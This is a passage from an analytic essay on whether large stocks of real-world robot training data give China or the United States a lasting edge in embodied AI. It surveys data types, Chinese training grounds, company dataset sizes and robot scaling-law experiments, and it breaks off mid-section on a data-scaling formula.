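# Does Real-World Physical Data Give a Country a Lasting Advantage in Embodied AI?

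## What is claimed about robot data and national advantage?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts through a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a drone, a driverless car or a humanoid robot. In *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) define such systems as ones that interpret sight, sound and touch, decide what to do, act, and learn from the result. Many humanoids do not meet that definition because they can do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave. American companies usually call the field "physical AI", and Chinese officials call it "embodied intelligence".

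A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. Embodied AI replaces most of that program with a model trained on recorded examples, and recordings of physical work are scarce. Several analysts of competition between the United States and China argue that the country that produces the most recordings will gain a lead that others cannot close. They usually cite China, which has dozens of state-backed collection centres. Some prominent robotics researchers disagree, and expect models to learn mostly from cheaper kinds of data.

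### How a robot learns from recordings

Most developers now build robot foundation models, large models that learn from many tasks and data sources before engineers adapt them to a particular robot and job. A developer typically starts with a language model and adds parts that handle vision and movement. The resulting model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a list of numbers, which the robot's controller turns into motion. Sergey Levine, co-founder of the American company Physical Intelligence, explains in Peterman's interview *Sergey Levine* that one model can drive robots with different numbers of joints. If a robot has fewer joints than the list has entries, the extra entries are zeros.

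Much of the training is imitation. At each instant, a recording pairs an observation (images, joint positions) with the action the demonstrator took in pursuit of a goal. Given the same observation and goal, the model outputs an action, and training adjusts the model to shrink the gap between its action and the demonstrator's over millions of instants. A film of someone folding a shirt contains observations but no recorded actions, so there is nothing to compare the model's output with. Much of the dispute over robot data is about how well researchers can fill in the missing actions.

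Developers first pretrain a model on a large and varied collection of data. In post-training, they adapt it with a much smaller set that is close to the intended job, often from the robot that will do it. Some also let the robot practise and reward it for success, which Levine favours as a way to raise reliability from 95 percent to nearly 100. According to *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* (Yan, 2026), the American company Generalist AI pretrained its GEN-1 model on roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from people with wearable devices, then used about one hour of robot data per task.

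### What each kind of data holds

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while the robot logs its sensor and motor data. In robot-free capture, a person does the task with a handheld gripper or sensor glove that tracks the hand. Egocentric video is first-person film of people at work, usually from a head-mounted camera. Simulation data comes from a physics program in which a virtual robot performs the task. Generated data comes from a video or world model, a network that has learned how scenes change and can produce footage of actions that nobody performed. Deployment logs are records from robots already at work.

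*Physical AI* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, ranks human demonstrations by how close they are to something a robot could execute, with teleoperation the closest and egocentric video the farthest.

| Kind of data | Robot joint motion | Force and touch | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Yes, with the commands that caused it | Only if the robot carries the sensors | Narrow range of settings; the operator's habits and the interface's delay shape the movement |
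| Robot-free capture | No; engineers must convert the hand's path | Only with added touch sensors | The robot may be unable to reach or follow the path |
| Egocentric video | No; software can estimate hand positions | No | No evidence that a robot could do the same |
| Simulation data | Yes, but virtual | Computed, not measured | Friction and contact differ from reality |
| Generated data | No; software infers it from the footage | No | The footage may not match real physics |
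| Deployment logs | Yes | Only if the robot carries the sensors | Routine work dominates |

Force and touch are hard to record even with a robot present. A force sensor in the wrist measures the total push and twist on the hand, but not how the pressure spreads across the fingertips. A touch-sensitive pad registers only contact with its own surface. Some force sensors can take thousands of readings a second, and reducing them to the frame rate of video can lose the moment when an object begins to slip. Many teleoperation datasets lack force and touch signals. DROID, a well-known dataset with 350 hours of recordings from robot arms at many sites, contains video, joint states and commands, and the catalogue in *Physical AI* lists no force or touch readings for it. RH20T, another large dataset, has force readings throughout but touch readings in only one of its configurations.

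### The claim that a data lead accumulates

An (2026) makes the claim most fully in *The Robotics Data Gap*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group concerned with technological rivalry. Phillip An runs Allston Labs, which works on robot-data infrastructure, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

An writes that language model developers took trillions of words from the internet at almost no cost per word, but that a robot "cannot learn to fold clothes from Wikipedia". Someone has to demonstrate the fold on a rig that costs $50,000 to $150,000, and one worker produces fewer than 200 demonstrations a day. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest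 teleoperation dataset then on record held about one year of data.

Because the data is so costly to make, An regards the centres that make it as infrastructure and compares them to the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company whose chips much of the electronics industry depends on. The Chinese state paid for its centres and set common standards for them before there were customers to justify the expense. The stock of recordings grows as the centres run, and An expects this to give the first mover an advantage that is "increasingly difficult to replicate".

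An also answers two obvious objections, that simulation or phone video could replace physical data. Software can turn one recorded movement into millions of variants, but An argues that every variant depends on a real recording and that a simulator cannot reproduce friction or sensor noise that nobody has measured. Phone video shows what a successful fold looks like but does not record the joint torque and pressure that separate a firm grip from a slip. An concedes that low-cost recording may be enough for tasks that need less precision, and rests the argument on dexterous work such as assembly, chores and care of the elderly.

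Other analysts reach the same conclusion but emphasise different factors. The newsletter Six Degrees of Robotics, in *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, calls the centres an industrial policy to widen China's data advantage "into a moat", and says the head start is in the process that will produce every later model. Cheung (2026), in *The Deployment Gap*, published by the Wilson Center, focuses more on robots at work than on the centres. Beijing is enlisting state-owned enterprises as guaranteed early customers. Their orders put robots into real workplaces, where they produce data that is used to improve the robots, and better robots then win more orders.

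Two steps in An's argument are weaker than they look. If every synthetic variant needs a real original, a country needs some real recordings, but not necessarily as many as its rival. The comparison with TSMC also overlooks how much easier it is to copy a dataset than a chip factory. An does not hold the strongest version of the claim, concluding that the United States can close the gap with the right policies and granting that no country, including China, can gather the full variety of data alone.

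### The case for substitutes

Jim Fan, who directs AI research at NVIDIA, expects teleoperation to fade. In spring 2026 he wrote on social media that "Teleop is so 2025" (Fan, 2026). That July he told an audience in Paris that a person can steer a robot for at most 24 hours a day, and in practice for about three, according to humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026). He would replace those hours with egocentric recordings of people and with simulation.

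The main evidence is *EgoScale* (2026), a project by NVIDIA researchers. They pretrained a model on more than 20,000 hours of human video and no robot data, and its error fell predictably as the amount of video increased. After they added 50 hours of recordings from sensor gloves and four hours of teleoperation, the robot could sort cards and handle syringes, the kind of dexterous work An's argument depends on. NVIDIA sells the chips that simulation and large-scale training need, so Fan's employer has as much at stake as An's.

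Fan and An disagree less in principle than their slogans suggest, because Fan's recipe still includes real physical recordings, some of them from a robot. They differ over how many are needed. If four hours of teleoperation are enough, any country with a robot can collect that much. But if reliable work in thousands of factories takes millions of hours, An's centres matter a great deal.

Levine takes a position between them. Levine argues that a model should first learn from a great deal of robot data because only then can it make good use of video and simulation, much as a trainee pilot understands a flight simulator by knowing what the real world is like. Levine offers some evidence for this. After a model had trained on many kinds of robot, it represented human video and robot recordings of the same task in nearly the same way. That supports An's view that real data is needed. But Levine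 also warns that data, unlike oil, is not a commodity that one can simply buy more of. A robot that welds cars can record a million welds a month, but a model would learn little from them beyond welding. A country could therefore have the most hours of robot data and still lack the variety that makes the data useful.

### The same argument in 2018

In 2018, Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, made a similar case about AI in general. Gao and Wu (2018), in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, reported that Lee told a Beijing forum that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia. In his book *AI Superpowers*, Lee argued that the great discoveries in AI had been made and that countries were now competing to apply them, which favoured the country with the most data. Pressman and Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI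 Superpower Could Reshape the World*, reported the book's forecast that China would lead in AI within a decade. In a talk at New York University, Lee suggested that China could pull ahead in business AI in as few as two years.

Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), replied that data has five dimensions: quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. China led in depth, because its apps recorded more of each user's daily life, and in access to data from public spaces. The United States led in quality and diversity. China's large population was a misleading guide even to quantity, because WeChat, which dominated the Chinese market, had 1.1 billion users, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide. Sheehan also warned that data would lose value relative to advanced chips and research talent if AI systems learned to generate their own training data in simulation.

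*Messier than Oil*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a related objection about military AI. It argues that a country's total raw data means little, because data is useful for particular applications, and that the advantage goes to the country that first has data for a given application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. This objection weakens the claim about robots less than it weakens Lee's, because training grounds exist to produce labelled recordings of specific tasks. A country that builds many of them could well be the first to have data ready for training, at least for those tasks.

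Lee's two-year forecast failed. American companies led when large language models arrived, and Arun Sundararajan, a technology and business scholar, told The Wire China that the prediction of Chinese leadership "seems to have been premature". The economist Roach (2023) pointed out that language models do best with a free flow of ideas, which Chinese censorship restricts. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* gives computing power as the main reason for the American lead, and says the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. Neither attributes the lead to a shortage of Chinese data.

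The episode is only modest evidence against An. Language models were trained on public text that developers in many countries could gather, and An's argument depends on robots having no such common supply. Lee's forecast was wrong because the leading technique changed and a different input became the scarce one. Fan in effect predicts another such change.

### A company's lead and a country's

A company gains an advantage when its model learns from data that competitors lack. Its country gains one only if the data, or the models and robots that come from it, spread to other companies at home, or if a single company grows big enough to sustain the industry by itself. People who compare national totals tend to write as if one owner held all the recordings.

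Neither China nor the United States has solved the problem of access to data. China's factories could supply rich data, but Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found that Chinese developers often struggle to access it, and some industry leaders have asked the government to open up data held by its agencies and state-owned enterprises. An notes that American companies run separate data pipelines that are closed to one another. Robot makers also can't always keep the data their robots record. NVIDIA, for example, describes its partner Skild AI as training on deployment data "where permitted".

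Company data also crosses borders. Micro1 pays thousands of people in more than 50 countries to film household chores with phones strapped to their heads, so where a recording is made may reveal little about who will train on it. Facebook similarly gathered data from users abroad. The Chinese state, however, can pool data across companies. According to Six Degrees of Robotics, Chinese policy gives companies access to nationally coordinated data infrastructure, and the better that works in practice, the more a national total matters.

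### Five conditions

For physical data to give a country a lasting advantage, five things have to hold together:

1. More real-world data makes better robots, and keeps doing so at the scale a leading country can reach.
2. One country has much more of it than its rivals, in a form its developers can use.
3. Substitutes such as simulation, human video and data from other types of robot fall short.
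4. The data stays inside the country, and so do the models that have absorbed it.
5. The lead outlasts rivals' efforts to copy, buy, substitute or collect.

An argues at length for the second and third conditions but says little about the fourth. A claim that depends on five conditions is easy to overrate. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the whole claim would be about 33 percent likely. But the conditions are not independent. If substitutes fall short, real recordings become more valuable, and rivals have more reason to steal them, buy them or build their own centres. Strong evidence for the third condition therefore makes the fourth and fifth somewhat harder to meet.

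## Who holds the most robot training data today?

No public count shows who holds the most robot training data. China has the most robots and by far the most facilities dedicated to recording them. But the largest datasets that individual companies report in China and the United States range from half a million to just over a million hours, and at least two of the three largest contain no robot data. Published figures use different units and measure different things, so any ranking depends heavily on what is counted.

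### China's training grounds

Chinese companies and officials call the collection centres "embodied AI training grounds". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and two partners counted more than 70 in operation across 18 provincial-level regions at the end of June 2026, and another 46 under construction or planned. Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026) lists 14 in Zhejiang and eight each in Shandong, Jiangsu, Guangdong and Beijing. Six months earlier, SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) put the total above 40, with about two dozen fully operational. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives at least 30 for the end of 2025. The counts probably use different definitions, but on any of them the number in operation at least doubled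 in half a year.

The centres train robots on similar tasks. About 86 percent have mock-ups of factory work, and logistics and material handling make up nearly 40 percent of the factory scenarios they have disclosed. Around 30 percent have a medical rehabilitation module. With dozens of centres teaching robots to move boxes, the hours of data will grow faster than the variety.

Local governments pay for most of this. The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan cost 200 million yuan ($29 million), according to Emirates 24|7's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race*, and the province has a 10-billion-yuan fund for humanoids. Some of the money goes directly to robot makers. eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* reports that three state-backed centres brought the manufacturer UBTech 566 million yuan in sales. An August 2026 Reuters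 investigation of nearly 1,000 public tenders, republished in full as SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, found that Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier.

Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) from investors in the same six months, according to The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). That is about sixty times the procurement figure, although some of the money may have come from state funds.

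Governments are spending before there is much of a market because of the national plan. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy and steers AI research towards physical uses, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The plan forecasts that humanoids will become commercial only towards the end of the period.

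A June 2026 action plan is meant to move robot training from mock-ups into workplaces. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), it requires every provincial region to identify at least 20 priority settings for real-scene training. Reuters reported that the requirement covers only ten provinces, which would mean about 200 settings instead of more than 600. Tian's *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry* reports that local governments and state-owned firms have less than six months to show that robots work in these settings.

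### A day at a training ground

The largest centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, has nearly 200 trainers and 100 humanoids, according to *Domestic reboot* (Hou, 2026). The district government built it with the robot maker Leju. A trainer wearing a headset and holding two control levers moves slowly, and a robot copies the movements to take a medicine bottle from a cabinet, sort a parcel or leaf through an office file. The system logs the robot's joint angles and grip force. Each record lasts from a few seconds to a few minutes, and Zhu Kai, the centre's general manager, told The Standard that a single basic skill takes thousands of sets of data.

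Xinhua (2026) presents "robot trainer" as a new profession. Fudi Luo, a former art teacher, now trains robots in Beijing in eight-hour shifts. "The robot doesn't know what fatigue is, but I do," Luo said in an interview carried by All About Industries. Trainers at a Shanghai company wear exoskeletons and open and close a microwave door hundreds of times. They call themselves "cyber-laborers", and one, a computer science student, described the job as fine but a bit boring.

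A robot trainer's shift yields much less usable data than its length suggests. At UBTech's centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, a novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. When Reuters visited in April, a dozen trainers were working in a room with more than 100 robots.

The centre in Cixi, a manufacturing town in Zhejiang, can be used to estimate what the whole network could produce. It opened in May 2026 with 40 robots and can generate over 30,000 hours of robot data a year, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026). That is about 750 hours per robot, or three hours per working day, which matches Jim Fan's estimate of what teleoperation achieves in practice. If 70 centres each produced as much, they would record about two million hours a year. Some centres are much bigger than Cixi's, but few are likely to run at capacity.

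The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has more than 150 robots and aims to build a dataset of one million hours. But by September 2026 it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside clients, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026). The centre also trains its own Tiangong robots, so it probably holds more than it has delivered.

Some people in the industry think these quantities are far too small. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, told a forum in July that the field may need about 100 million hours of data before a robot can do common tasks straight out of the box, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. At two million hours a year, the training grounds would need fifty years to collect that much. Yao also runs AgiBot's data subsidiary, so he has a reason to favour a large number, but the time required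 helps explain why collectors have started to gather data without robots.

### Recording people instead

Yao's subsidiary, Maniformer, says it has collected over one million hours of high-quality data without using robots. That is more than thirty times what the Beijing centre has delivered and about half of what the entire network of training grounds might record in a year.

The e-commerce company JD.com is working with the city government of Suqian, its founder's home town, to produce 10 million hours of data in two years. Rest of World describes a "data collection neighborhood" where residents film their own housework, and reports that workers at an elderly care centre and a kiwifruit farm wear head-mounted cameras. JD.com eventually wants 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers to take part. In Guangdong, data vendors equip assembly-line workers with head cameras and wrist sensors,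 though some factory owners refuse because they expect the equipment to slow the line.

Paying people to record everyday tasks is cheap. Gao Bo, a woman in her fifties in Shandong province, earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour filming herself doing chores for six hours a day, and companies offer about the same rate for recording with handheld grippers. At that wage, JD.com's 10 million hours would cost 200 million yuan, as much as the Hubei training centre alone. Cameras, processing and checking would add to the bill. A rival paying ten times as much for labour would spend about $300 million on the same number of hours, which a large technology company could afford. Low wages and willing local governments give China a head start in this kind of collection, but they don't make it hard for others to follow.

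### American collections

Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of training data in November 2025, when it published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, none of them from robots. It has since trained GEN-1.5, which came out of eight months of continuous pretraining, according to tbreak.

Another American company, Dyna Robotics, has reached one million hours of data in the tests behind its Dyna-2 model. *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports this figure and also reports that a single data vendor supplies Dyna, Google DeepMind, Figure, 1X and Genesis AI. If so, the purchased data gives none of the five much of a lead over the others, and adding up the firms' hours would count some recordings several times.

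Other American efforts look smaller. In the newsletter essay *Data Hunger*, jeffxiong writes that Scale AI has 100,000 hours of training video and that Tesla employs dozens of people to act out movements for its Optimus humanoid. Generalist writes that earlier models with success rates above 90 percent depended on "enormous teleoperation datasets". American developers may well therefore hold large robot datasets whose size they have not published.

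American robot data collection is mostly privately funded. SiliconANGLE contrasts China's state-funded centres with an American robotics industry that runs on venture capital, and jeffxiong describes American collection as market-driven and scattered. Neither identifies a public American programme like China's. American companies also outsource much of the recording to workers in developing countries because American labour costs too much. Chinese companies can record in China, which analysts told Rest of World may help them build robots that suit Chinese homes and factories. Outsourcing may capture a wider variety of kitchens, tools and habits, though nobody has measured this.

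### Japan, South Korea, India and Europe

For other countries, the firmest numbers count robots rather than data. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that in 2025 Japan installed 36,219 industrial robots, South Korea 30,000, Germany fewer than 25,000 and India almost 10,500. The United States installed almost 38,500, and China installed 354,000, or 59 percent of the world total. These figures show where robots work, but they are only a rough indication of where people could record them.

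Japan and Germany have a clearer position in robot parts. Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan make 90 percent of the special ball screws that let a robot position itself precisely, according to *China’s ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (2026) by the Berlin institute MERICS. South Korea has its own humanoid makers, but almost every team at the RoboCup football tournament it hosted in July 2026 used Chinese robots.

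### Why the totals cannot be ranked

The main published figures look comparable until one asks what each of them measures.

| Holder | Figure | What it measures | Robot present? | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | Nearly 30,000 hours | Deliveries to clients so far | Mostly | Staged | Yicai Global |
| Cixi training ground | Over 30,000 hours a year | Capacity | Yes | Staged | Xinhua |
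| Shijingshan training centre | Over 6 million "data points" a year | Annual output | Yes | Staged | Local government |
| Maniformer (AgiBot) | Over 1 million hours | Stock | No | Not specified | Yicai Global |
| JD.com | 10 million hours in two years | Target | No | Homes and workplaces | Rest of World |
| Generalist AI | Over 500,000 hours | Stock used in training | No | Everyday activities | Generalist |

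The first difficulty is the units. Beijing Shijingshan's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing* (2025) reports output in "data points" without giving their length. Six million of them would come to about 17,000 hours if each lasted ten seconds, or 100,000 hours if each lasted a minute. If the centre's 100 robots work at Cixi's pace, the average would be 45 seconds, which is plausible but still a guess. Centres also differ in what they keep. Shijingshan keeps failed attempts as data, while trainers at Liuzhou say one movement in 50 or 300 is usable. An afternoon's work could therefore count as hours of data at one centre but minutes at another.

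Robot data and robot-free data can't be added together either, because a robot-free hour lacks the robot's commands and costs a small fraction as much. The analyst Poe Zhao, citing industry estimates, told Reuters that the sector has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data, yet Maniformer alone claims twice that. The difference between the two kinds of data probably explains why these figures conflict. Both can be right only if Zhao's figure leaves out robot-free recordings or applies a stricter standard.

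A national comparison also depends on who can use the data, and a small shared stock may count for more than a large private one. The 30,000 hours from Beijing have already gone to other companies, while Generalist keeps its half million hours for its own use. Some other Chinese centres also share data. A robotics founder in Hangzhou told Xinhua that training data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan, and that the city's pilot base now provides it in one place. But MERICS found that datasets remain hard to pass between companies because software and robots don't follow common standards.

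China probably has the most hours of data that include a robot's own commands, given its centres and their capacity. The two countries are close in recordings made without robots, but China would be well ahead if JD.com's plan succeeds. Neither lead is secure enough to meet the second of the five conditions, that one country has much more data than its rivals in a form its developers can use.

### Two million robots with little to teach

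Comparisons of the two countries often cite China's industrial robots. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counts 2,027,000 of them, about four and a half times as many as in Japan, the next largest user. If all of them produced training data, rivals would struggle to catch up.

Very few industrial robots produce useful training data. Most are fixed, single-purpose machines that make the same movement whatever is in front of them, so their logs contain no examples of a robot responding to its surroundings for a model to imitate. Many don't need a camera, and without one there are no images to pair with the movements.

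The most automated factories are poor places to film people, too. At Xiaomi's electric-car plant in Beijing, over 700 robots weld, rivet and glue in the body workshop, 91 percent of assembly is automated, and Reuters saw few workers on the floor. The electronics and packaging plants of Guangdong are better places to film because people still do the handwork there. The IFR expects AI to spread widely among conventional industrial robots over the next five to ten years, and arms that respond to what they see would produce more useful logs.

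### How many humanoids?

Humanoids are the other common yardstick, and the counts for 2025 conflict.

| Source | Chinese humanoids, 2025 | China's share | World total this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERICS | 12,800 produced | About 90% | About 14,200 |
| Xinhua | 14,400 shipped | About 80% | About 18,000 |
| BofA Global Research, via SigmaLive | About 19,000 shipped (calculated from its share) | 95% | About 20,000 |

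Fortune (2026) gives a fourth share, 85 percent. The gap likely comes from differing definitions. The robot that the Chinese company Galbot places in pharmacies has a head, arms and torso but rolls on wheels, and UBTech reports its 1,079 "full-size" humanoids separately. Including or excluding wheeled and small models could easily change a count by several thousand. The difference between production and shipments does not explain the gap, because companies can ship more robots than they make only by drawing on inventory, and they made too few in 2024 to have built up much.

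The numbers for 2026 are larger and just as imprecise. Zhu Kai says China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. An industry ministry official said in July that the country expects to build more than 100,000 in 2026, which would require more than three times as many in the second half as in the first.

What the robots do after delivery matters more for training data. Zhu estimates that fewer than 5 percent of those 23,000, or fewer than 1,150 machines, can do practical tasks on a production line. Many others dance at promotional events, where they rent for $440 to $600 a day. Making so many robots does help China somewhat, because its developers can buy data-collection hardware cheaply. Leju's full-size Kuavo, the model at Shijingshan, sold for about $46,000 on average in 2025. American developers lost access to new Chinese robot models in July 2026, when the Trump administration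 banned their import.

### Complaints from the buyers

Several robot makers, who should benefit most from this collection, told Yicai that the quality of data from collection companies is uneven. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, said that the collection facilities lack the atmosphere and complexity of real factories and shops, so some companies have started collecting their own data. This weakness affects how the robots perform. Reuters reported that a model can do a task at one workstation and fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes.

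In *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026), Wang Xiaogang, chairman of Ace Robotics, argues that better recordings will not be enough unless companies design the robot and the collection method together. He also thinks too few robots work in real settings, where the most useful data comes from.

Three employees at the Liuzhou centre told Reuters that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because running costs are high and its data sells for little. If staged robot data were as scarce and valuable as the strongest version of the national-advantage claim requires, factories and robot makers should be willing to pay more for it, though a young market may not have found the right price yet.

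The government has responded with a quality standard for embodied AI datasets. More than 40 organisations drafted it, and it was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. Xinhua expects it to shift attention from scale to quality. It could also make the totals easier to compare if centres count the same things.

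## How much does more real-world data improve a robot?

The first of the five conditions is that more real-world data makes better robots, and keeps doing so at the scale a leading country can reach. There is good evidence that more data helps. Developers in China and the United States have trained versions of the same model on different amounts of data, and the versions with more data usually did better. It is much less certain that the gains continue at a leading country's scale. Each extra hour of data helps less than the one before, varied work helps far more than repetition, and the published success rates come from far less data than the millions of hours that Chinese companies plan to collect.

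### Power laws and logarithms

When a model trains on more data, its error usually falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve, which researchers fit to small experiments and use to predict the results of larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues made the method famous in 2020 by showing that the errors of language models fall as a power law. *Physical AI* notes that some of the trends they found hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

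For an amount of data D, a power law has this form:

error = floor + A × D^(−β)

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Researchers estimate the constants A and β from their results. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error above the floor by 2^(−β), which halves it if β = 1 and reduces it by about 19 percent if β = 0.3. With β = 0.3 and a floor of zero, a robot that fails 25 times in 100 would fail about 20 times after one doubling and 16 after the next.

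A logarithmic law usually describes success instead of error:

success = a + b × log₂(D)

Under this formula, each doubling of the data adds b percentage points to the success rate, however much data there already is. The formula can hold only over part of the curve, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) fits a formula of this kind to robots pretrained on between 100 and 50,000 hours of egocentric video.

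On both curves, the ratio between two datasets' sizes matters more than the difference. Going from one million to two million hours is one doubling, just like going from 10,000 to 20,000, but it takes a hundred times as much recording. A lead of half a million hours is therefore large over a rival with 50,000 hours but small over one with two million.

### Generalist's three models

Generalist AI ran one of the largest scaling experiments on physical recordings for GEN-0, its model of November 2025. Generalist pretrained versions of the model on different portions of its 270,000 hours, then adapted each version to 16 sets of tasks, including building Lego and packing fast food. It measured next-action error, the gap that imitation training tries to shrink, on recordings that the model had not seen. The error fell as a power law with no floor:

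L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are constants that vary by task. The company uses the formula to estimate how well a model would handle clothes after training on a billion sequences.

The law held only for large enough models. Models with one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, soon stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. A country with a huge stock of recordings therefore also needs the computing power to train models large enough to benefit from them.

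Generalist also tested GEN-0 on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which version they were watching. When each version had only 5.6 hours of task data, those with more pretraining had higher success rates. The highest success rates, up to 99 percent in some cases, required the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data.

GEN-1, released five months later, reached the same level with about an hour of robot data per task. On three tasks (servicing a robot vacuum, folding boxes and packing phones), Generalist found average success rates of 19 percent for a model without pretraining, 64 percent for GEN-0 and 99 percent for GEN-1.

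Extra data can explain only a small part of that jump. The pretraining set less than doubled, from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000, while the average failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. For data alone to cause that drop, the failure rate would have to follow a power law in the amount of data with an exponent of almost 6. Exponents fitted to the other robot experiments in this section range from about 0.3 to 0.84. Generalist also credits better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes to how the model runs on the robot. A rival with less data could adopt or reinvent most of these.

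The newest version needs even less task data. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, the model watched a single demonstration lasting a few seconds and succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or unzipping a pouch. With five minutes of data per task, it reached 83 percent. Its prediction error was still falling when Generalist published the results, but engineers had changed the architecture along the way, so the decline reflects both their improvements and the additional data. The tasks were short and simple, and 83 percent is too low for most paid work.

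Generalist's results suggest that a large pretraining set makes each new task easier to teach. *Physical AI* describes a similar result from the Toyota Research Institute, where a pretrained model matched single-task training with three to five times less data for the task. If this continues, broad pretraining sets will account for more and more of the value of data. Generalist built its set without teleoperation, the training grounds' main specialty.

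### Xiaomi's success rates

Generalist published its scaling law in terms of prediction error. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi, measures how success on real robots changes with the amount of pretraining data. The researchers pretrained versions of a five-billion-parameter model on 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent of about 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then gave every version the same post-training. They tested the versions on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects the models had never seen.

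The success rate rose from 26 percent with no pretraining on actions to 53 percent with 2,500 hours and 75 percent with 20,000. The last doubling of data added six percentage points, and the team saw no sign of saturation. A power law with no floor and a logarithmic law both fit these results, but their predictions soon diverge. The table shows each curve fitted through the results for 2,500 and 20,000 hours.

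| Hours of pretraining data | Measured success | Power law (β ≈ 0.3) | Logarithmic law (7.3 points per doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 100,000 | – | 85% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 92% | Over 100%, so impossible |

The power law predicts that cutting failures to 1 percent would take roughly 800 million hours of data, while the logarithmic law predicts no failures after about 210,000 hours. Neither forecast is very reliable, since GEN-1 reached 99 percent success on a few tasks by other means. The gap between them shows that a few measurements aren't enough to estimate the value of the next million hours with much confidence. Yao Maoqing estimates that the field needs 100 million hours, which is between the two forecasts.

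Xiaomi limited this experiment to 20,000 hours of data because of its computing budget. Its final model trained on more than 100,000 hours, which Xiaomi (2026) says came from over 1,700 household, commercial, industrial and outdoor settings. The team then taught the model four new tasks (packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing boxes), using an average of fewer than ten hours of data per task. The model succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence.

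Each model had ten attempts per task, and Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of its 40 attempts while π0.5 succeeded in 16. That difference is too large to be luck, although the true success rates could plausibly be from 60 to 86 percent for Xiaomi's model and from 26 to 55 percent for π0.5. The cause is less clear, because π0.5 is more than a year older and Xiaomi's model had already learned from over 7,200 hours of recordings from Xiaomi's own robots, which probably made the test easier for it.

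Generalist claims that an hour of robot data is enough, and an hour per task can teach a robot to fold one kind of box very reliably. But Xiaomi used those 7,200 hours to train a robot to follow instructions in homes it has never visited. The training ground in Cixi could record that much data in about three months at full capacity, so a rival taking Xiaomi's approach would need one or two such centres, far fewer than a network of seventy.

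### Fifty demonstrations, then somewhere new

More hours of data help mainly when they show the model something new. The best controlled evidence comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely at Tsinghua University. The team collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They concentrated on two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

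In the main experiment, people demonstrated each task in 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in each and repeating the task 120 times. The researchers trained models on subsets of these recordings and scored them in eight new places with new objects. They defined the gap as the distance from a perfect score of 1. For the mouse task it followed this curve, where n is the number of places:

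gap = 1.263 × n^(−0.683)

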